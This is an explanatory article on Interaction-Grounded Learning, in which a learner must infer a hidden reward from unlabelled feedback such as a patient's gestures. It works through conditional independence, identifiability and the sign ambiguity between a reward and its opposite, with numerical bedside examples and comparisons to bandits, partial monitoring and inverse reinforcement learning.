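# Learning a hidden reward from feedback alone: when it can be recovered, and why its sign is ambiguous

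## A learner that sees reactions but never a score

Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL) is a machine learning problem in which a learner faces a situation, acts, and observes a reaction, such as a gesture, a brain signal, a click, or a sentence. The learner must learn which actions are better without being given a score or told what the reactions mean. "Grounding" here means attaching a meaning to a signal that arrives without one. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* and proved that a learner can solve it under certain assumptions.

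Suppose a device at the bedside of a patient who cannot speak occasionally offers her water, music, the lamp or a blanket. She responds by raising her hand or tapping her fingers, and a camera films the gesture. The device has no record of which gesture goes with a welcome offer, or of whether the gestures mean anything, and she cannot explain them.

### One round

Each offer is one round, and a round has four steps.

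1. The environment produces a *context* x, which is everything the learner observes before it acts: the hour, the temperature of the room, and, if several patients share the device, who is in the bed. Contexts come from a fixed distribution, independently from round to round.
2. The learner chooses an *action* a out of K possible ones. Here K = 4.
3. The environment generates a *latent reward* r, which is 1 if the offer was welcome and 0 if it was not. The learner never observes it.
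4. The environment also generates the *feedback* y, here the film of the patient's hand, and the learner does observe that.

After many rounds, the learner has only a set of triples (x, a, y). The reward may involve chance, since the same patient at the same hour does not always want the same thing. The theory therefore uses the expected reward R(x, a), which is the probability that action a is welcome in context x.

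A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions from contexts, possibly with some randomness in it. Its *value* V(π) is the expected reward it earns per round:

V(π) = E[R(x, a)], with x from the environment and a from π.

Suppose the device meets only two contexts, hot afternoons and nights, equally often. On hot afternoons the patient welcomes water with probability 0.8, music with 0.3, a blanket with 0.1, and the lamp never. At night she welcomes a blanket with probability 0.7, water with 0.3, and music and the lamp with 0.1 each. (The probabilities need not add up to 1, because she may want two things at once, or none.) A policy that always offers water has value (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, and one that offers an item at random has value 0.3. The best policy, written π\*, offers water on hot afternoons and a blanket at night, and its value is 0.75.

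The device doesn't know the probabilities used in these calculations, but it can guess the reward from the gesture. A *reward decoder* ψ maps the feedback y to a number between 0 and 1, ideally the probability that the reward was 1 given that feedback. The learner can then use ψ(y) in place of the missing reward r and rate a policy by its average decoded reward. It must learn both the policy and the decoder from the same triples, and errors in the decoder make the policy worse.

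*Regret* measures how well the learner does along the way. It is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always following the best policy:

Regret(T) = T · V(π\*) − E[R(x₁, a₁) + … + R(x_T, a_T)].

Over 1,000 rounds, a device that offers things at random has a regret of 1,000 × (0.75 − 0.3) = 450 welcome offers, and one that always offers water has a regret of 200. Both regrets grow in proportion to T because neither device improves. The usual goal for a learning algorithm is a proof that its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues has a regret that grows roughly like T^(2/3), and *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proves the same rate for feedback that varies between people. Ignoring constants, that rate means a loss of about 0.1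 per round after a thousand rounds and 0.01 after a million. The learner cannot compute its own regret, which is a measure used in the proof.

### The same round with the reward shown

If the device could see r, the problem would be a *contextual bandit*, which researchers understand far better. Bandit problems are named after slot machines and have been studied since 1933 (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). Two standard applications in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) are web advertising, where the context describes the page and the action is the advertisement, and clinical trials, where the context describes the patient and the action is the treatment. In both, the learner finds out how well its choice worked but not how well the alternatives would have worked, so it has to try actions that look inferior in case they are not.

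*Supervised learning* removes that difficulty as well. When a picture comes with its correct label, the learner can tell whether any possible guess would have been right. In the bedside case, this would be like someone writing down each time which of the four things the patient would have welcomed.

The table shows five rounds. The four columns of zeros and ones list every reward, and a supervised learner would see all of them.

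| Context | Water | Music | Lamp | Blanket | Offer made | A bandit learner sees | An IGL learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot afternoon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Water | 1 | Raised hand |
| Night | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Music | 0 | Tapping fingers |
| Hot afternoon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Lamp | 0 | Tapping fingers |
| Night | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Blanket | 1 | Raised hand |
| Night | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Music | 0 | Raised hand |

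The labels in the last column make the device's task look easier than it is. The device gets only a few seconds of video each time and has to work out for itself that the difference between raised hands and tapping fingers matters, and not, say, the light in the room. In the bottom row, she raised her hand by mistake, although she did not want music. A bandit learner would not have to account for such mistakes, because it observes the reward directly.

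Xie and colleagues explain how their problem differs from several older ones with imperfect or missing rewards. In *partial monitoring*, the learner also gets indirect feedback, but most of that work assumes a known function linking the feedback to the true loss. *Inverse reinforcement learning* recovers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and here there is no expert to watch. In *latent bandits*, a state of the world is hidden, but the learner still observes its reward.

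Xie and colleagues assume a stationary environment, in which the patient's habits stay the same throughout. Real people might exaggerate or change a gesture once they suspect that the machine doesn't understand it, but the paper leaves the case of a helpful, adapting human to future work.

### Where the problem came from

People who build brain–computer interfaces met this problem well before it had a name. Such an interface typically records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and turns it into instructions for a machine. One useful signal is the *error-related potential*, a brain response to an event the person did not expect. If a cursor moves the wrong way, the user's EEG looks slightly different from when it moves the right way. This difference varies between people and tasks, so each user traditionally spent 30 to 40 minutes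 producing labelled examples for calibration before the interface could do anything useful.

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) tried to remove the calibration step. This is difficult because the machine has to understand the feedback to learn the task, but has to know the task to understand the feedback. In their test, an agent had to find the cell a user had in mind on a 5-by-5 grid, using EEG recorded in an earlier experiment instead of signals from a live user. Since there were only 25 possible targets, the algorithm could look for the one that made the signals most consistent. In one run shown in the paper, it identified its first target after 85 steps, whereas the standard procedure needed 400 steps for calibration alone.

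The researchers had already tried an earlier version of the method on live users, which is a stronger test than using recorded signals. Four people steered an agent to a target with no calibration in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014), and eight did so in the follow-up, *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015). The group had started out with a robot that arranged cubes while a person commented aloud. The person could use any words, such as "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, as Grizou recounts in *An intriguing AI paradigm*.

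The 2021 work added a guarantee and a general definition that allows for contexts and feedback of any kind. Its leading example is a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals. Xie and colleagues also had in mind a robot that learns one person's own hand gestures, a smart speaker that learns how its owner sounds when pleased or annoyed, and brain–computer interfaces that recalibrate themselves as the sensors shift. Perhaps the most striking case is locked-in patients, who may be conscious but cannot make the deliberate responses that calibration needs. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) added an eye tracker for typing, which would learn from the gaze of a user with the paralysing disease ALS whether it had correctly identified where the user was looking. These were hoped-for uses of the method, and the 2021 experiments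 used pictures of handwritten digits.

Research has since moved towards software with many users. In a recommender system, two people who like an article equally may click, scroll and comment differently. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of conversations with large language models, in which a follow-up question can show that the last answer was bad, although the user never enters a rating.

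### Conditional independence

Almost every theorem about IGL rests on an assumption of *conditional independence*, so it is worth working through one case with numbers.

In the bedside example, the gesture is conditionally independent of the offer, given the reward, if someone who already knows whether an offer was welcome can't guess the gesture any better by learning what the offer was.

Suppose that on hot afternoons the device offers water 100 times and music 100 times. Water is welcome 80 times and music 30 times, in line with the probabilities above. The patient raises her hand after 90% of welcome offers and, through inattention or a tremor, after 20% of unwelcome ones.

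| Offer | Times offered | Raised hands | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, welcome | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Water, unwelcome | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Music, welcome | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Music, unwelcome | 70 | 14 | 20% |

In total, she raises her hand 76 times for water and 41 times for music, so the gesture is related to the offer. But she raises her hand for 90% of welcome offers and 20% of unwelcome ones, whether she is offered water or music, so the offer affects the gesture only through the reward.

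This makes an unreliable signal usable. For any offer, the share of raised hands is 0.2 + 0.7 × (the probability that the offer is welcome), which gives 0.76 for water and 0.41 for music. The offer that gets more raised hands is therefore the better one, even though a single gesture is often misleading. A decoder's scores also keep the offers in the right order. Of the 117 raised hands, 99 followed a welcome offer, so the ideal decoder scores a raised hand at about 0.85. Only 11 of the other 83 responses did, so it scores those at about 0.13. Averaging these scores for each offer rates water at 0.67 and music at 0.43, which is half the gap between the true figures of 0.8 and 0.3. Xie and colleagues state the general point informally, saying that the decoder's mistakes affect every policy in the same way.

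The calculation relied on two things from outside the data, the reward used to split the counts and the assumption that the raised hand means "yes", which cannot be determined from the gestures alone.

Now suppose the assumption fails. The patient likes to conduct, so she raises her hand every time music is welcome. When water is welcome, she raises her hand only half the time, because she is often already reaching for the cup. She still raises her hand for 20% of unwelcome offers. She then raises her hand 40 + 4 = 44 times for water and 30 + 14 = 44 times for music. A device that counts raised hands would rate the two equally, although she wants water far more often.

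Branches of the literature differ mainly in how much independence they assume. *Full conditional independence*, the 2021 assumption, means that given the reward, the feedback depends on neither context nor action, written y ⊥ (x, a) | r, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The conducting patient violates this assumption, but she can still satisfy *context conditional independence*, y ⊥ x | (a, r), which Xie, Saran and colleagues introduced in 2022. It allows her gesture to depend on what the device offers, as long as it does so in the same way in the afternoon and at night. *Action conditional independence*, y ⊥ a | (x, r), suits a device that serves a whole ward. The patient's identity is part of the context, so one patient may raise a hand where another blinks, but each must react to welcome water in the same way as to welcome music.

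## Identifiability, and why it fails without assumptions

The independence assumptions all restrict how the patient's gestures can arise. We can see why a learner needs some restriction of this kind by asking what it could infer without any, given unlimited rounds.

Economists faced a similar problem in 1915, when Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand (Lewbel, *The Identification Zoo*, 2018). More price records of the same kind would have helped estimate the supply curve more precisely but would not have revealed the demand curve. According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), Tjalling Koopmans coined the word *identifiability* in 1949 and distinguished such problems from those caused by small samples.

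### Worlds that produce the same data

Call a *world* a complete description of everything the learner does not control: how often each context comes up, the expected reward R(x, a), and the probability of each feedback given the context, the action and the reward. A learner that tries every action in every context for long enough finds out how often each feedback follows each pair of context and action. That frequency is

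P(y | x, a) = R(x, a) · P(y | x, a, r = 1) + (1 − R(x, a)) · P(y | x, a, r = 0).

The learner observes only the left-hand side. If two worlds have the same contexts and the same left-hand side, then the triples (x, a, y) have the same distribution in both, whatever policy the learner follows. This is true even if the policy adapts to past feedback. The first round has the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner chooses its second action in the same way, and the same argument applies to every later round.

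Under Basse and Bojinov's definition, applied to this problem, a quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in all permitted worlds with the same distribution of data. An assumption can therefore make a quantity identifiable without adding data, by excluding worlds that would otherwise be permitted.

### The reward, the ranking and the best policy

A learner might try to recover the whole reward function R, the correct ranking of all policies by their value V(π), or only the best policy. Each goal is easier than the one before it. R and the contexts are enough to compute every policy's value, the values give the ranking, and the ranking gives the best policy, but none of these steps works in reverse.

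Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether data are sufficient to answer a question. The data are sufficient when any two reward functions that would produce them also give the same answer. They point out that recovering the reward function itself is often unnecessary.

The bedside device illustrates all three goals. With the welcome rates and imperfect gestures given earlier, the device detects a raised hand after 76% of offers of water and 27% of offers of a blanket on hot afternoons. At night the figures are 41% for water and 69% for a blanket. At least two other worlds produce exactly the same four frequencies. In one, she raises her hand after every welcome offer and no others. In the other, she does so in the afternoon, but at night she raises her hand after 69%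 of welcome offers and 27% of unwelcome ones.

| World | Water welcome, afternoon | Blanket welcome, afternoon | Water welcome, night | Blanket welcome, night | Value of always water | Value of always blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Exact gestures | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Vague at night | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

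Full conditional independence permits both the original world and the one with exact gestures, so even this strong assumption doesn't make the reward function identifiable. It does preserve the ranking of policies here, because every policy's value in the exact world is 0.2 + 0.7 times its value in the original. If the gestures may also depend on the hour, the ranking is no longer identifiable either, since always offering a blanket is worse than always offering water in the first two worlds and better in the third. The best policy in all three worlds is still to offer water on hot afternoons and a blanket at night, because within each context a more welcome item always gets more raised hands.

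Some methods deliberately aim no higher than this. For feedback that depends on the context, the 2024 algorithm of Zhang and colleagues uses an estimate that is too low for policies in general but close to the truth for the best one. (All of this takes for granted that a raised hand is a good sign. Without that, even the best policy is lost, as the next section explains.)

Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder version of the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a *potential*, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state of the environment. The potential changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. Over a whole sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting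 state. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, so the ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good policy.

### Feedback that repeats the context and the action

With no restriction on how the feedback depends on the reward, every reward function fits every possible set of data. The patient might choose her gesture based only on the item and the hour, in which case the gestures would have the same frequencies whatever she wanted.

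Assuming that the feedback reveals the reward is not enough to make learning possible. In 2022 Xie and colleagues gave an example in which the feedback reveals the reward perfectly and the learner still cannot succeed.

1. The feedback is an exact copy of the context and the action, y = (x, a). Imagine that the camera points at the clock and the tray, and the patient is out of the picture.
2. The reward is a fixed function of the context and the action, r = g(x, a), with no chance involved.
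3. Perfect decodability therefore holds. Someone who knew g could read x and a off the film and compute the reward without error.
4. The learner knew x and a before it saw the film. Its triples contain nothing except (x, a) twice over, and their distribution depends on the contexts and on the learner's own choices, but not on g.
5. Every function g therefore produces the same data, and the learner has no reason to prefer one to another.

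With two contexts and four items, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions g, and any algorithm behaves the same way under all of them. In each context, at least one of the four items receives a quarter of the offers or fewer, on average over T rounds. If that item is the only welcome one in each context, the algorithm earns at most T/4 while the best policy earns T, so the regret is at least 3T/4.

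Xie and colleagues conclude that whenever a learner has at least two policies to choose from, for every world in which an algorithm succeeds, there is another with the same observable data in which it fails.

The example shows that a perfect decoder can exist even when it is impossible to find. It may look contrived, since nobody would point the camera at the tray on purpose.

Each of the independence assumptions rules out the example when there are more than two contexts and more than two actions. The reward has only two values, so for any item, at least two contexts must share the same reward. The feedback still differs between those contexts, which violates context conditional independence. The same argument applied to actions shows that action conditional independence fails, and full conditional independence therefore also fails.

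### Why grouping similar feedback is not enough

The device could also sort its films into groups that look alike and treat one group as "welcome". This is *clustering*, a form of unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in unlabeled data. It can work when the groups are obvious, but Xie and colleagues proved in 2021 that it cannot work in general.

Their proof uses ten worlds with the same task. The context is a picture of a handwritten digit, the action is one of ten answers, and the reward is 1 if the answer names the digit correctly. The feedback is another picture of a digit. In world 3, the feedback shows a 3 if the answer is correct, and otherwise shows one of the other nine digits, each equally likely. The other nine worlds follow the same rule with their own digits.

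Suppose the learner gathers its data by answering at random. One answer in ten is correct, so in world 3 one feedback picture in ten shows a 3. The other nine answers in ten are wrong, and the feedback after them is split evenly among the other nine digits, so each of those also appears in one picture in ten. The distribution of pictures is therefore the same in all ten worlds.

A clustering method that uses only the pile must produce the same decoder in every world. Let r₀, r₁, …, r₉ be the average scores that this decoder gives to pictures of each digit, and suppose that r₀ is the lowest. In world 0, a correct answer scores r₀ and a wrong answer scores (r₁ + … + r₉)/9 on average, which is higher. A policy trained on these scores learns to answer wrongly every time, so its value is 0 when it could have been 1. If some other digit has the lowest score, the same happens in that digit's world.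 A decoder could avoid this by giving all ten digits the same score, but then the policy would have nothing to learn from. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a flawless contextual bandit algorithm for the second stage, so the failure doesn't come from a lack of data or a weak algorithm.

The data contain the information that distinguishes the worlds, but clustering discards it. The following table shows what happens when the context is a picture of a 7.

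| World | Feedback after the answer "7" | Feedback after any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| World 3 | Always a 3 | Any digit except 3 |
| World 5 | Always a 5 | Any digit except 5 |

In world 3, pictures of a 3 follow one of the ten answers to each context, and pictures of a 5 are spread over the other nine. In world 5, the digits are swapped. A learner that records each feedback picture with the context and answer that led to it can tell the worlds apart, provided it also knows that random answers are usually wrong. The best policy is the same in all ten worlds, so the theorem limits one kind of method and is not another failure of identifiability.

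Grouping is enough in some related problems. In reinforcement learning from rich observations, such as camera images, a learner may try to infer which hidden state of the environment produced each image. Xie and colleagues note that the learner can number these states in any order, because the numbering doesn't affect how policies compare. In IGL the hidden states are the rewards, so swapping 0 and 1 reverses the ranking of policies.

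### Partial monitoring: when the learner knows what the signals mean

In partial monitoring, unlike in IGL, the learner usually knows how its feedback relates to the loss. For every combination of action and hidden outcome, one table gives the loss and another gives the signal the learner will see. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a service that answers questions with either a cheap, weak language model or an expensive, strong one. Using the strong model incurs a loss of 1 per question, and its answers are treated as correct. Suppose that serving a wrong answer from the weak model incurs a loss of 5.

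| Action | The two models agree | The two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the weak model's answer | Loss 0, no signal | Loss 5, no signal |
| Ask the strong model | Loss 1, signal "agree" | Loss 1, signal "disagree" |

The service never finds out whether a weak answer it served was wrong, but it can send some questions to the strong model and count the disagreements. If the models disagree on 10% of questions of a certain kind, the weak model's expected loss on them is 0.5, and the service should use the weak model. The tables link agreement and disagreement to losses, as the decoder has to link feedback to reward in IGL. Without the tables, "agree" and "disagree" would be two arbitrary symbols.

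The condition behind this example is *global observability*. It requires that, for any two actions, the learner can assign numbers to the signals of all its actions so that the numbers add up to the difference in loss between the two, whatever the outcome. For the two models, "agree" gets −1, "disagree" gets 4, and the absence of a signal gets 0. With 10% disagreement, the average is −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5, so the weak model's average loss is 0.5 lower than the other model's.

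Because the tables are fixed, theorists could sort all finite games of this kind into four classes. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for opponents who may choose the outcomes freely.

- In *trivial* games one action is best whatever happens, and the regret is zero.
- In *easy* games the regret grows like √T. The numbers that compare two neighbouring actions, meaning two that can be tied for best, need only the signals of those two actions.
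- In *hard* games the regret grows like T^(2/3), because the learner sometimes has to take a third action just for the information. A spam filter that sees the true label only when it pays to ask is in this position if asking costs more than half as much as a mistake.
- In *hopeless* games the regret grows in proportion to T.

*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains that a game is hopeless when several actions might be best and the learner cannot distinguish them. The simplest case is "matching pennies in the dark", an example from *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* in which the learner guesses which side of a coin is up but never sees the coin. Similarly, an IGL learner learns nothing about the reward from feedback that only copies the context and the action. In partial monitoring, anyone can check the game's tables for this problem before the first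 round, which is impossible in IGL because it has no such tables.

### Learning from tests that disagree

A few works on partial monitoring drop the known link between signal and loss, and Xie and colleagues count them as special cases of IGL. *Sequential Learning without Feedback* (Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama, 2016) was the first. It studies problems like that of a clinic with a series of tests for a disease, each more accurate than the one before. For every patient, the clinic decides how far along the series to go, pays for those tests, and uses the result of the last one as its diagnosis. It never learns who was ill. It wants to minimise the cost of the tests plus the number of wrong diagnoses.

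The clinic can observe how often two tests disagree, but not which of them is right. For a first test with error rate γ₁ and a second with error rate γ₂,

γ₁ − γ₂ = P(the tests disagree) − 2 · P(the first is right and the second wrong).

The last term is the obstacle, so Hanawal and colleagues introduce *strong dominance*, the assumption that whenever one test is right, all later ones are too. The last term is then zero, and the rate of disagreement equals the improvement in accuracy.

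They checked strong dominance on real medical data and considered it approximately true, but even small violations can matter. On a diabetes dataset, a cheap classifier based on patient history was wrong in 32% of cases, and an expensive one that used all the measurements was wrong in 23%. The cheap one was right and the expensive one wrong in only 6.5% of cases. By the formula, the two disagree in 9 + 2 × 6.5 = 22% of cases. A clinic that relied on strong dominance would therefore expect the expensive test to reduce errors by 22 percentage points, when the true reduction is 9. If the extra cost is 0.15 per patient, the clinic would buy the test and be worse off.

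*Weak dominance* requires the extra cost of moving from the best test to any later one to be at least the rate at which the two disagree. With the diabetes figures, the condition fails only if the second test costs between 0.09 and 0.22 more than the first. Below that range the second test is worth buying, and above it the first is enough. In both cases, comparing the extra cost with the disagreement rate gives the right choice.

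This result concerns the easiest of the three goals. Hanawal and colleagues prove that a set of problems is learnable exactly when the distribution of test results determines a best action, even if the error rates stay unknown. They also prove that weak dominance essentially cannot be relaxed, because a rule that chooses correctly whenever the condition holds will choose wrongly on problems where it fails but the test results are of the same kind.

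When the extra cost is very close to the rate of disagreement, the clinic needs many patients to tell which is larger, so no single regret bound that grows more slowly than T covers all weakly dominant problems. *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection* (2019) later proved a rate of √T under strong dominance and about T^(2/3) under weak dominance, where the constant must therefore depend on the problem. Under weak dominance, its algorithm does equally well even if the tests are not in order of accuracy.

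## The reward and its opposite

The comparison of possible worlds in the previous section assumed that a raised hand is a good sign. Without that assumption, the patient might be raising her hand to wave an offer away and tapping her fingers when she is content. The same films then fit two opposite interpretations, and the device cannot determine which is correct, even with more films.

### Two patients, one set of films

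On hot afternoons the original patient raises her hand after 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of offers of water. A second patient with the opposite wishes and gestures would welcome water with probability 0.2 and raise her hand after 20% of welcome offers and 90% of unwelcome ones. She would also raise her hand after 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 76% of offers.

The exchange works in any world where the reward is 0 or 1. Write p₁(y | x, a) for the probability of feedback y after a reward of 1, and p₀(y | x, a) for its probability after a reward of 0. In this shorthand, the mixture that the learner observes is

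R · p₁ + (1 − R) · p₀.

Define a mirror world with the same contexts, in which

R′ = 1 − R, p₁′ = p₀ and p₀′ = p₁.

The mixture in the mirror world is

R′ · p₁′ + (1 − R′) · p₀′ = (1 − R) · p₀ + R · p₁,

which is the original mixture. The triples (x, a, y) therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, whatever the learner does. This is the *sign symmetry* of the problem. (With rewards of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the exchange would turn r into −r, hence the name.)

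The policies' values do change. A policy's value is the average of R over the actions it takes, so V′(π) = 1 − V(π) for every policy π, and the policy with the highest value in one world has the lowest in the other.

| Context | Offer | Raised hands | Welcome, original patient | Welcome, mirror patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot afternoon | Water | 76% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hot afternoon | Music | 41% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
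| Hot afternoon | Blanket | 27% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hot afternoon | Lamp | 20% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Night | Blanket | 69% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Night | Water | 41% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Night | Music | 27% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Night | Lamp | 27% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Offering water on hot afternoons and a blanket at night is worth 0.75 to the original patient and 0.25 to her mirror image. Always offering the lamp is worth 0.05 to the original patient and 0.95 to her mirror image. If a device serves the original patient but concludes that it is in the mirror world, it will end up offering the lamp or something equally unwelcome. It loses 0.70 per round compared with offering water and the blanket, or 700 welcome offers over 1,000 rounds. A device that offers things at random loses 450.

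Xie and colleagues made this argument in 2022 with a pair of "symmetric" environments. Their printed version leaves out the exchange, giving the two environments opposite rewards but the same distribution of feedback for each reward and action. A patient with the opposite wishes and the original gestures would raise her hand after 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34% of offers of water, so the device could easily tell her from the original patient. The condition should be that feedback after a reward of 1 in one environment has the same distribution as feedback after a reward of 0 in the other, and with that correction their conclusion stands.

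### Why independence cannot settle the sign

Conditional independence does not rule out the mirror world. Under full conditional independence, neither p₁ nor p₀ depends on the context or the action, and this remains true in the mirror world, which uses the same two distributions with their roles exchanged. Context conditional independence and action conditional independence also survive the exchange. All three assumptions condition on the reward, and conditioning on r is the same as conditioning on 1 − r, because each determines the other.

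Perfect decodability doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because if a decoder ψ recovers the reward without error in one world, 1 − ψ does so in the other.

What conditional independence restricts is how the reward sorts the rounds into two groups. It has no bearing on which group is worth more.

But full conditional independence narrows the choice a great deal. Under this assumption, the probabilities of a raised hand after a reward of 1 and of 0 are two fixed numbers, q₁ and q₀. The share of raised hands after any offer is then q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) · R(x, a). Another permitted world must produce the same shares with its own two numbers and its own reward function R′. If the shares vary, this is possible only if R′ = c + d · R for some constants c and d, and then V′ = c + d · V for every policy. A positive d preserves the ranking of the policies, while a negative d reverses it. The world with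 exact gestures in the previous section had V′ = 0.2 + 0.7V, and its mirror image has V′ = 0.8 − 0.7V.

So after unlimited rounds the learner is left with one ranking of all the policies and its reverse, and a single yes-or-no fact would decide between them. Under the weaker assumptions, the learner has more than one sign to determine. There is one for each action if the gesture may depend on the offer, and one for each person if it may differ between people.

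Telling the reward from its opposite requires a fact from outside the data that treats 0 and 1 differently. Knowing that most random offers are unwelcome is enough, because a random offer is welcome with probability 0.3 in the original world and 0.7 in the mirror world. The reliability of the patient's gestures doesn't help, because the mirror patient's gestures are just as reliable.

The theorems on IGL include a fact of this kind as a separate assumption. Xie and colleagues (2021) found that the quantity their learner maximises can peak both at the best policy with a correct decoder and at the worst policy with a decoder that reads every signal backwards. Their independence assumption allows both peaks, so they add a condition about a baseline policy known to be bad, which makes the correct peak higher. Zhang and colleagues (2026), who study conversations of several steps, also assume a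 form of conditional independence and still state that learning the best policy is impossible without breaking the symmetry. Wherever the choice of action matters, they require the expected rewards of the K actions to add up to less than K/2. The expected rewards of the four items at the bedside add up to 1.2 in both contexts, which is below 2. For the mirror patient they add up to 2.8, so the assumption excludes her.

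Research on learning rewards from people usually assumes more about the feedback. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) counts a statement as feedback only if it translates into a constraint on the target reward, so each new piece of feedback can only shrink the set of rewards that remain possible. A gesture with no agreed meaning doesn't constrain the reward by itself. The films constrain it once the learner adds an independence assumption, but whenever R remains possible, so does 1 − R.

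### Renaming states and renaming rewards

In reinforcement learning with rich observations, the learner can number the hidden states in any order without harm. For example, a robot might move between a few rooms and see only camera images. No two images are alike, but each can come from only one room. The robot has no list of the rooms, so it has to discover them. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) calls such an environment a *block Markov decision process* and gives an algorithm that explores it outwards from the starting point by repeating three steps.

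1. The learner trains a function to guess, from the current image, which room it was in just before and which action it took there.
2. Images from the same room lead to the same guesses, so the learner groups the images by their guesses and numbers the groups.
3. It estimates how its actions lead from group to group, and works out a policy for reaching each group.

Du and colleagues prove that, if the rooms differ enough in how the robot gets to them, the groups match the true rooms one to one. The robot may call the kitchen "2" and the hall "1", or the other way round. When it visits the kitchen, it records the reward it observes under whichever number the kitchen has, so every policy earns the same under either numbering.

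Later work on these environments relies on the same freedom. In *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs*, Jedra, Lee and colleagues (2022) let the learner explore without rewards and reveal the reward function afterwards. In *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025) give the learner the reward function from the start, as a function of what it observes and does, so the reward doesn't depend on how the hidden states are named. Their algorithm has a regret of about √T + n, where n is the number of possible observations, so discovering the hidden states adds only a fixed amount of regret. Once they are discovered, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the problem reduces to an ordinary one with a small number of states.

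Renaming the states is harmless even when a single observation doesn't reveal the state. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case and bounds the learned model's error up to a renaming of the states. Such a model is still good enough for planning and can be reused for several tasks with different rewards.

In IGL, by contrast, the names of the hidden states are their values. The robot can go to room "2" and observe a reward, but once the device has found the group of raised hands, it has no second signal that shows what a raised hand is worth, so it cannot correct a reversed ranking. Xie and colleagues, who borrowed their method from work on hidden states, therefore had to add a separate step to break the symmetry.

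Jedra and colleagues measure error by counting the observations that the learner has put in the wrong group, after renaming the groups in whatever way makes that count smallest. This is sensible for rooms, but by the same measure a reward decoder that interprets every gesture as its opposite would have no errors.

### Shaping keeps the best policy, reversal does not

The ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is much less harmful. It consists of *shaping*, which changes the reward by a potential but leaves the optimal policies the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states the result for an expert who maximises the reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, and so picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. Two rewards lead such an expert to the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping.

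*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to infinitely many states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the rewards may also differ in situations the expert has no chance of reaching. In the proof, shaping adds the same constant to the value of every policy.

Each bedside task has a single step, so there is no next state, and shaping can only add a number that depends on the context, such as 0.10 for every item on hot afternoons and −0.04 for every item at night. The items keep their order within each context. Reversal changes the reward by (1 − R) − R = 1 − 2R(x, a), which on hot afternoons is −0.6 for water and +1 for the lamp. This change depends on the action, so reversal is not a kind of shaping, except in the trivial case where all the items in a context are equally welcome.

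| Change to the reward | Always lamp | Random offers | Always water | Water on hot afternoons, blanket at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Shaping, as above | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Halving | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| Reversal | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Econometricians remove the freedom to shape by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known. Kang's example is a model of when to replace bus engines, which specifies the cost of a new engine. With the bedside device, a fact of this kind would also rule out the mirror patient. A nurse might know, for example, that the lamp is never welcome on hot afternoons, when the mirror patient would always welcome it.

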